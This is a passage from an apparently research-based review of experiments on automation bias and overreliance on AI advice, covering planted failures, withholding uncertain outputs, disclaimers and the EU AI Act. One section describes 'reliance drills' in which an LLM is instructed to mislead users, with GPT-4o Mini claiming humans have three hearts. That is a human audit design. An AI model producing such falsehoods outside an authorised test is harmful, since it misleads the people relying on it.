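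| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The effect lasted for the two hours of the longer sessions. Students who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and neither group's checking declined significantly. Trust in the aid fell sharply among the students who had seen the early failure, then partly recovered. The two errors after 20 correct diagnoses could be an early sign that the lesson was fading, or just chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last two months.

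The extra checking didn't take significantly longer. However, the researchers didn't measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, rejecting an extra 1% of its correct outputs would outweigh the 16-point fall in acceptance of wrong ones.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and telling people to check more won't fix it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That seems right if "prevented" means eliminated, but an early failure did cut the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from nine to two.

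### Debugging an AI before relying on it

A later experiment exposed people to AI failures in a more concentrated form, with disappointing results. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had 234 online participants decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's verdict with the most influential words highlighted, and could then change their answer. They did this for ten reviews, went through eight more, and finished with another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

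In the middle part, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight reviews. They corrected the AI's highlights, said whether its verdict was right, and then got feedback. The researchers made the AI wrong on half of these reviews. One group saw the AI's failures first, another saw its successes first, and a third saw them in random order. The control group judged the same reviews as ordinary cases, without feedback.

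| | All debugging groups, before → after | Failures-first group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Final answers agreeing with the AI | 68% → 66% | 71% → 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
| Relative AI reliance (corrected own mistake when the AI was right) | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.43 → 0.29 |
| Relative self-reliance (kept own right answer when the AI was wrong) | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.61 |

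In the failures-first group, this looks like a scepticism effect, because people accepted much less of the help they needed and became hardly any better at resisting wrong advice. The self-reliance figures are rough, since each set contained only two wrong verdicts. Participants overall were already relying on the AI too little. They averaged 64% correct across all four groups and both sets, while copying every verdict would have scored 80%.

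He and colleagues suggest that a bad early impression of the AI led people to underrate it. But participants guessed that it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews, before any debugging, and about 5.8 of the last ten. Most of the underrating was there from the start, though these averages include the control group and could hide a change in the debugging groups.

The figures in the table compare each debugging group before and after the exercise. When He and colleagues compared the changes across all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant difference. The drop could therefore have come partly from fatigue, since participants took 51 minutes on average. I think the experiment is good evidence that the exercise didn't help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

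One likely reason failures helped in the spacecraft simulator but not with hotel reviews is that the students could look up readings that settled whether a diagnosis was right, whereas the readers had only the review and some highlighted words. The students were also inclined to trust an aid that was nearly always right, so a failure corrected that tendency, while the readers already distrusted theirs. Finally, one failure before a run of successes represents a good AI more accurately than a set of examples in which it is wrong half the time.

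### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI's output during ordinary work to see whether the user notices. An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct an LLM to mislead the user. In their example, GPT-4o Mini follows such an instruction and explains convincingly that the average human has three hearts.

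The main illustration is a hypothetical medical practice in which an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients. As a drill, one draft in every thousand would contain a small but important medical error, and the email system would block it if the doctor tried to send it. A doctor who sends 50 of these emails a day would meet a drill about once every 20 working days. Someone who failed would first get a warning and later, if necessary, a course. If many people kept missing dangerous errors, the drill results could also help the organisation decide when to give up on training and remove the AI altogether.

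Hunter and colleagues want investigators to stop a drill before it causes harm, and to keep drills out of live systems where the danger is always too high, such as nuclear command and control. They also worry that drills will make employees anxious, or lead them to reject too much good advice or switch to an outside chatbot that has no drills.

Hunter and colleagues describe a procedure but don't report a trial of it. The closest evidence is Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, where the early wrong diagnosis worked much like a drill because it came unannounced and students who followed it found out it was wrong when the alarm stayed red. Qazi and colleagues also planted errors, but to measure physicians' mistakes rather than to test whether physicians did better afterwards.

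Doctors pass a drill by rejecting the planted errors, so a doctor who rejects every draft always passes. Before anyone tries this at scale, investigators should also count how many sound drafts each doctor rejects. The errors an LLM makes when told to mislead may not resemble the ones it makes by itself, in which case the drills could train doctors to catch the wrong kind of error.

### What training adds to limiting access

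Unlike a filter that relies on the system's own ratings, training could protect reviewers from confident errors. Of the 44 students who had seen an early failure, 42 rejected the spacecraft aid's wrong diagnosis, even though the aid presented it in the same way as its correct ones. They needed to be able to find the fault themselves, which they had spent hours practising. Training reviewers to be suspicious is much less useful if they can't work out the right answer.

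Limiting access has the advantage of not depending on memory or mood. A filter applies the same cut-off at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, and a new employee gets the same protection as an experienced one. Training has to start again with each new employee. It may also have to start again when the developer replaces the model, because lessons about the old model's mistakes may not fit the new one. (A filter needs retesting then too, but the developer can do that once for everybody.)

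### Awareness as a legal safeguard

The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies on reviewers knowing about the problem. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 also required providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to take measures towards sufficient AI literacy among their staff. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone complying with either article will need the amended wording.

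Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias applies only to providers, when it should apply to deployers instead or as well. Automation bias occurs at the deployer, where a person reviews outputs under the workload and incentives her employer sets. A provider can improve the interface and the instructions but can't give her more time per case. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The 2024 version of Article 4 covered both providers and deployers, but it concerned AI literacy in general.

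Their objection about enforcement is harder to answer. To prove that an overseer was biased, a regulator would have to know what she should have decided, and for many decisions no one knows. An official who rejects an asylum claim after an AI recommends rejection may have deferred too readily or may have agreed for good reasons.

They also question whether the law should rely on awareness of automation bias when it could regulate the risk directly. For example, the Act doesn't treat a design that encourages overreliance as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that compliance doesn't depend on a one-line definition.

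In the spacecraft experiments by Bahner and colleagues, one group of students knew that the aid could fail and had been told to cross-check it, which is roughly what Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act asks for. Even so, 80% of them overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Tests with planted errors would be a better basis for a standard than awareness. They would also make overreliance easier to prove, because the investigator would know the right answer in advance. A provider or deployer could then report how many planted errors its overseers caught and how many correct outputs they rejected.

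## Experiments on withholding AI outputs

A withheld output can't mislead a reviewer, and experiments can measure how much harm this prevents.

### Wrong answers that people never see

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested people with six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, some participants had access to the model's answers and others had no AI, and everyone could decline to answer.

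In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also scored the answers. Some participants in these earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. The "wrong" column is the remainder after the other two columns.

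| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment by results | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no payment by results | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment by results | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, payment by results | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When pay didn't depend on results, people who never saw the AI's answers gave wrong answers 38% of the time, compared with 92% for people who saw them. Of that 54-point difference, 34 points were extra "I don't know" responses and 20 were extra right answers. So seeing the AI's answers led some people to answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and led some to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right.

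People were also more confident when they had the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who were not paid by results rated theirs at an average of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it, although their share of right answers was 10% with AI and 28% without it.

Paying participants for accuracy partly offset the harm from the AI's advice. In the last experiment, it doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the advice. In the two experiments where paid participants had to request advice, they requested it less often than unpaid ones, but they still did far worse than people without AI. Based on the figures in the table, a paid participant with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for one without AI.

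These results show the benefit of a perfect filter. The model was nearly always wrong, so withholding all its answers deprived people of almost no right ones. Newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right, so withholding all their answers would have deprived people of many right ones. A real filter withholds some right answers and lets some wrong ones through. The experiments measured only the harm from wrong answers, so their results aren't enough to set a cut-off using the break-even rule. The comparison group also had no AI at all, whereas a reviewer working with a filter still sees the AI's answers to other questions.

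### Learning when to stay silent

A filter can use the person's first answer as well as the AI's confidence. Noti and Chen built one like this for their pretrial-release task. They had reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's estimate worse.

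Their *advising policy*, a rule for when to show the algorithm's estimate, works as follows:

1. A risk algorithm, trained on 47,141 past defendants, estimates how likely a defendant is to violate the terms of release.
2. The researchers take 6,250 estimates that 250 people made without advice. They know what each defendant went on to do, so they can mark every case in which the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's. This was so in 33% of cases.
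3. They train a second model to predict those marks from the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate.
4. A new person gives her own estimate first. If the second model predicts that the algorithm's is closer, she sees it and may revise hers. Otherwise she sees nothing and her first estimate stands.

The same algorithm can therefore give advice to one person and withhold it from another on the same defendant. A filter based only on the AI's confidence can't do this, because it ignores how good the person's own answer is.

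The researchers tested the policy on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so higher is better. In the last two columns, an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Non-violators rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
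| On random cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was closer | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The learned policy did better than always giving advice, while withholding advice at random did worse, so the benefit depends on which cases get no advice. The learned policy made the right choice 74% of the time. The last row shows how much people could gain from a policy that was always right, but no real system could match it because the researchers used the defendants' actual outcomes to decide when to show advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, higher than people using the learned policy.

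The learned policy also changed which mistakes people made. About 326 in 1,000 defendants in the data violated their terms. At that rate, people would rate about 102 fewer non-violators per 1,000 defendants as high risk under the policy than under constant advice, but about 31 more violators as low risk. A court that considered rating a violator as low risk more than about three times as bad as rating a non-violator as high risk would prefer constant advice.

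The training marks probably explain part of this shift. Most defendants don't violate their terms, so the lower estimate is usually closer to the truth. A model trained on those marks will tend to show the algorithm's estimate when it is lower than the person's and withhold it when it is higher. People then revise their estimates down more often than up. To avoid this, a developer could give missed violators more weight in training.

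Selectively withholding advice also kept people giving useful estimates of zero risk. People without advice estimated the risk as exactly zero 10.5% of the time, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never gave a zero. People who always saw its estimates almost never did either, while people using the learned policy did so 11% of the time. Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's mistakes after it was switched off, and selective withholding may limit that kind of imitation.

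### Automating, assisting or staying silent

A designer can also let the AI decide without a reviewer in cases where it is very reliable. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues give a method for choosing between automating the decision, showing a person the AI's assessment, and leaving the person to work alone.

Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true. If the AI decides, it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. The designer shows people many such statements with the 80% figure and measures how often they classify them correctly. If they are right less than 80% of the time, the AI should decide such cases alone, and if they are right more often, a person should decide. Repeating this for every probability *x* gives a curve, V(x), of people's accuracy when they see *x*.

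The curve also indicates whether to show the probability. Suppose half the doubtful cases have a 40% probability of being true and half have a 60% probability. If people see these figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they don't, they know only that these cases are true half the time, so their accuracy is V(0.5). Showing the figures is better if V(0.5) is below that average, as it is when the curve is *convex* (bends upwards). This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, and not on how the AI words it or which other cases the AI decides.

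To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people each classify 30 Wikipedia-based statements as true or false. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but they did well on different cases. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the AI. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues call this *underresponse*, and attribute almost all of it to participants' overconfidence in their own information rather than to distrust of the AI. For example, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true.

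Confident predictions also made people work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. The information in confident predictions still outweighed the lost effort, which could otherwise have justified hiding them. The curve was roughly convex, which under this method means the AI's probability should be shown whenever a person decides.

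The researchers used the curve to predict how accurate five policies would be:

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without AI assistance | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 73.2% |
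| People decide everything without AI assistance | 67.3% |

They then tested all five policies on new participants. Every result was within 1.6 points of the prediction, and the top two policies did not differ significantly. Withholding the AI's output on doubtful cases therefore made almost no difference, but withholding it on every case lowered the result by about 6 points.

This effect is much smaller than the one Marcoccia and colleagues found, probably because participants saw different information. In this experiment, an output such as "52% likely to be true" hardly gave participants an answer to accept. They also learned that the probabilities were calibrated, and saw the correct classification after each statement. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants saw fluent answers, with no probability attached, to questions they could barely answer themselves. Withholding doubtful outputs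 may thus matter most in systems that can't indicate how uncertain their outputs are, but those systems also lack a good score for choosing which outputs to withhold.

When the AI decides the cases it is confident about, no reviewer can catch its errors in them. Average accuracy still rises, because people reviewing those cases overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Automating them is therefore worthwhile for sorting statements about Wikipedia articles, but not where one kind of error is disastrous or the law requires a person to decide.

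People can add less when the AI is better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate that the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the old curve and the new model's probabilities, without a new experiment on people, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's figures as they did to GPT-4o's.

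### How people react to silence

Withholding some outputs can change how people treat the others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two sound options, and whenever the AI made a recommendation, it was one of those two.

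One group read that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would help. In two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth, these participants saw "No advice available." The other group got advice every time. In two of those four decisions, the AI advised them to take the other sound option, even if they had already chosen a sound one. In the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to change their answer.

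The 115 participants who considered themselves most knowledgeable about finance accepted this final advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes given no advice earlier, and 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the other 340, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of sometimes giving no advice differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016). This difference depended on how expert participants thought they were, not on how well they chose before seeing advice.

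These results do not show that withholding advice reduces overreliance. All the advice was sound, so participants had no wrong outputs to accept, and advice was withheld on random decisions rather than doubtful ones. The experiment measures a side effect of withholding, which is how the absence of advice on some decisions changes people's willingness to accept it on later ones. With a real filter, people would accept more confident errors as well as more right outputs.

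Wolczynski and colleagues think the AI's silence helped the self-described experts by sparing them the effort of comparing its opinion with their own. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference.

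Another possible reason is that the comparison group received pointless advice. A confident person who has picked a good credit card may get tired of an AI that tells her to pick a different, equally good one. When their first answer was unsound, self-described experts in that group accepted advice 57% of the time before the two manipulated decisions and 41% afterwards. In the group with silences, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers found no sign that people who had met more disagreement later accepted less advice, but with so few self-described experts, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Adding a group that got only confirmations on the two manipulated decisions would settle whether pointless advice was the reason.

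These results only partly fit Noti and Chen's finding that rarer advice has more influence, since here withholding outputs increased acceptance only among people who thought they knew the subject. Novices may feel they have lost help they needed. Earlier studies of chatbots that refuse requests on safety grounds, reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues, also found that refusals frustrate users. An organisation that tested a filter on experts and novices together might see no average effect and miss opposite changes in the two groups.

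### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A system can also withhold its verdict but still show what it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this. People recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker could assist them by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

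Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's output to show people for the doubtful sentences. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using groups of about 72 people. The table compares the main kinds with no assistance.

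| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate (79% against 71%) | No detectable change (64% against 62%) |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
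| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Search results with quotations were the only assistance that significantly improved accuracy across all the doubtful sentences. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were more accurate when the AI was right, but their accuracy fell by about as much when it was wrong. The quotations produced a gain and no measurable loss, so by the break-even rule they would be worth showing even if the AI's verdict were usually wrong.

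Warnings did not prevent the overreliance. Everyone who received assistance read several times in the instructions that the information could be misleading, and those who saw a verdict also read that it could be incorrect. One group saw a low confidence figure beside the verdict, which served as a warning about that specific case, and still did worse than unassisted people when the verdict was wrong (p = 0.042). The experiment can't show how much the general warnings helped, because every assisted group read them, but it does show that removing the verdict and reasoning prevented harm that remained after the warnings.

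The AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. It may find a good quotation and misread it, in which case a person who sees only the quotation can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted cases by the verdict rather than by the quality of the evidence. If the search had mostly returned misleading pages, hiding the verdict would have protected people less.

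People also have to read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker that was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw its verdict and certainty, and could open two pieces of evidence in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both pieces for every claim, and only three never opened any. By contrast, most people in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment never followed a link to a source. Warren and colleagues' participants probably opened more evidence because the text was one click away in the same window. Their task, which was to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, may also have encouraged them to open it.

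Participants used 73% of the right predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, but neither kind significantly changed these figures. However, 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Warren and colleagues always showed the verdict and offered the evidence, so they couldn't measure the effect of either. Their results suggest that an explanation can take the place of reading the evidence, which may be one reason Jain and colleagues' raters did better with quotations alone.

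The benefit of evidence may not last as people gain experience. After comparing different kinds of assistance, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. Using their majority vote on the 280 doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unassisted votes. Practice may explain some of this difference, because the unassisted votes came from the first round and some of the later raters had practised in between. In a final round, practised raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% for individual raters at the start. Evidence no longer made them more accurate on the doubtful sentences, while the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004). For these raters, withholding the verdict still prevented harm, but withholding all AI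 output worked just as well.

Handing doubtful cases to people also helps less on some other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgments across several kinds of task raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even a filter that picked out exactly those items could have added at most 8.9 points.

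## Experiments that tested warning and withholding together

Very few experiments have compared a warning with withholding on the same doubtful outputs. The cleanest early one is *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), which used wildlife photographs. It separately varied whether people learned that the AI's prediction was uncertain and whether they saw the prediction.

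### Photographs that the AI was unsure about

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more photographs than rangers can look through, and about seven in ten contain no animal. Bondi and colleagues used an AI to filter out the empty ones. It scored each photograph for the presence of an animal, and people judged the roughly 1% with scores in an uncertain middle range. They estimate that this would cut people's work from about 302 hours a month to at most 3. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it classified itself and 57.7% of those it left to people.

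The researchers picked 80 of the doubtful photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each of 198 online participants judged all 80, with 20 under each of four conditions: no message, the AI's prediction alone, the flag "AI model deferred" alone, or the flag with the prediction. The flag with the prediction is a case-level warning, and the flag alone is abstention with a notice.

| Message beside the photograph | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
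|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | 71% | 42% | about 56.5% |
| Flag and prediction (warning) | about 67% | about 51% | about 59% |
| Flag only (abstention) | about 73% | about 51% | 61.9% |

Bondi and colleagues give the overall accuracy for only two of the four messages; the other two figures are calculated from averages they report. In the last two rows, the separate accuracy figures for right and wrong AI predictions are rougher. They assume that people did equally well under both messages when the AI was wrong, because the paper describes people as performing at chance in those cases.

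Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a flag raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, hiding the prediction raised it by about 2, and doing both raised it by about 5.5. Showing only the flag was therefore about 3 points better than showing the flag with the prediction, on the same photographs. The flag (p < 0.001) and hiding the prediction (p = 0.003) each improved accuracy significantly, with no sign that either effect depended on the other. The paper doesn't report a direct test of the 3-point difference.

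The warning reduced overreliance. People accepted 58% of the wrong predictions without the flag and about 49% with it, which is also how often they gave the same wrong answer when they saw no message. But they also rejected slightly more of the right predictions, about 33% instead of 29%. On photographs that the AI got right, people who saw the flag did about 6 points worse if they also saw the prediction. The wording "AI model deferred, but predicts" may have pushed them away from answers they would have given unprompted. The 6-point figure depends on the assumption about the last two rows, though the statistical tests also show that the flag strongly affected how much right and wrong predictions influenced people.

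The flag helped even when people saw no prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the flag to mean the photograph was difficult and examined it more carefully, but the researchers didn't record how long anyone spent looking.

### The break-even point for a doubtful prediction

An unflagged prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, showing it improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right on more than 8.7 ÷ (5.1 + 8.7), or about 63%, of such photographs. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it handed over, so withholding its predictions would be slightly better. Showing them would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points on those photographs, compared with about 1.8 points in the experiment, where the AI was right only half the time.

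Wrong predictions had more influence partly because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. People working without any message were right 58% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, right predictions could have corrected up to 42% of answers and wrong predictions could have spoiled up to 58%. The overlap lowered these limits to about 34% and 51%, a proportionally larger reduction for right predictions.

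Right predictions corrected about 15% of the wrong answers they could have corrected, and wrong predictions spoiled about 17% of the correct answers they could have spoiled. People were therefore about equally open to both kinds, and the asymmetry came almost entirely from how many answers each kind could change.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) similarly reports that correct AI predictions added less when people and the AI had similar strengths. On the task where this was most marked, 30% of participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). It is reasonable to ignore an AI that makes the same mistakes you do, but experts may not notice the overlap. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as if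 it were independent of their own information. If a blurred scan misled both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

People also follow an AI most when they are least sure. In the photograph experiment, seeing the prediction increased agreement with it by 11.6 points when people had low confidence and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 36% at the highest, although the analysis covered only 27 people. This is a problem for any system that shows doubtful outputs, because the cases that are hard for the AI are often the ones where reviewers most want its answer.

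The 63% figure may be too high for other settings, for two reasons. The AI was right on nine of the ten practice photographs, which prepared participants poorly for photographs on which it was right half the time. Participants also saw all four messages mixed together, so a prediction without the flag may have looked like a high-confidence one. Both would make wrong predictions more persuasive.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets, other ways of using AI or people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. The flag helped both, but the messages combined slightly differently for each.

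### When clinicians learn that the AI has deferred

A notice that the AI has abstained can also make decisions worse. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on real cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own treatment. The AI scored each condition separately, so the system could withhold one score and show the others.

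Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the filter had identified at least one prediction as harmful. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of those the filter had identified. The researchers built the filter from the known diagnoses, so it caught every wrong prediction. They also made it withhold some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of all those withheld. The table covers only the conditions that the filter identified.

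| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be more harmful in these patients. Accuracy was 5 points higher with withholding than when clinicians saw the predictions, but the researchers tested each group only against the cases without AI, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

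Clinicians may have read "defers to you" as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a score. In an exploratory comparison, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. Experience with AI might explain this difference, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

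Like Bondi and colleagues' participants, these clinicians had reason to think that the AI had found the case difficult, and they rated cases as slightly harder when it deferred. They still made no fewer mistakes than without AI. One likely reason for the difference is that someone shown a photograph without a prediction has only the photograph to judge from, whereas these clinicians had other scores on the same screen. No group had scores left out without a notice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of seeing an incomplete set of scores. There was also no group that saw the doubtful scores with a warning attached.

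### A disclaimer, highlighting and a hidden answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared warnings with a partial form of withholding on advice written by GPT-4o. They had 400 people answer two hard LSAT reasoning questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and answered again. Each person saw one version of the advice throughout:

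- a plain answer with a short explanation
- the same answer and explanation with a disclaimer asking the reader to verify the information
- the same answer and explanation with uncertain words in red or pink
- the explanation without the final answer

The highlighting marked words the model had given a low probability, below about 37% for red and 61% for pink. To hide the answer to an LSAT question, the researchers had GPT-4o write an argument for one option without naming it. For the jars, they deleted the last step of the calculation. Hiding answers this way differs from abstention because it was done on every question, doubtful or not, and a reader could still work out the model's answer. It also differs from Jain and colleagues' quotations, since an argument for a wrong option still leads the reader towards that option.

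The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it, and advice is good if it would have improved the participant's own estimate. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain answer.

| | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
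| LSAT: ignored good advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |
| Jars: ignored good advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33%* |

Hiding the answer reduced overreliance more than the disclaimer did on both tasks, but it increased underreliance. On the jar task, people had to finish the arithmetic to find out what the AI recommended, and many who were happy with their own guess probably didn't bother. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, while the disclaimer added hardly any time.

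On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer improved both figures. Neither improvement was significant alone, but the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence because Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

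The jar results depend on what counts as following advice. If it means adopting the AI's number almost completely, people followed 32% of bad advice when it was shown without a disclaimer, 21% with the disclaimer and 33% with the answer hidden. By that standard, the disclaimer reduced overreliance and hiding the answer did not. A warning may lead people to move only part of the way towards a bad answer, which a graded scale can detect but a yes-or-no task can't.

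None of the three changes made a significant difference to accuracy on either task. Across all versions, participants got 36% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46% right after the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

Less overreliance didn't mean noticeably better answers, partly because Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance. Each LSAT question had five options and most first answers were wrong, so many of the switches counted as overreliance didn't lower accuracy. Participants also couldn't properly follow the disclaimer, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment on hedged medical answers, people were free to search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges did give better answers.

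### How the break-even point depends on the reviewer

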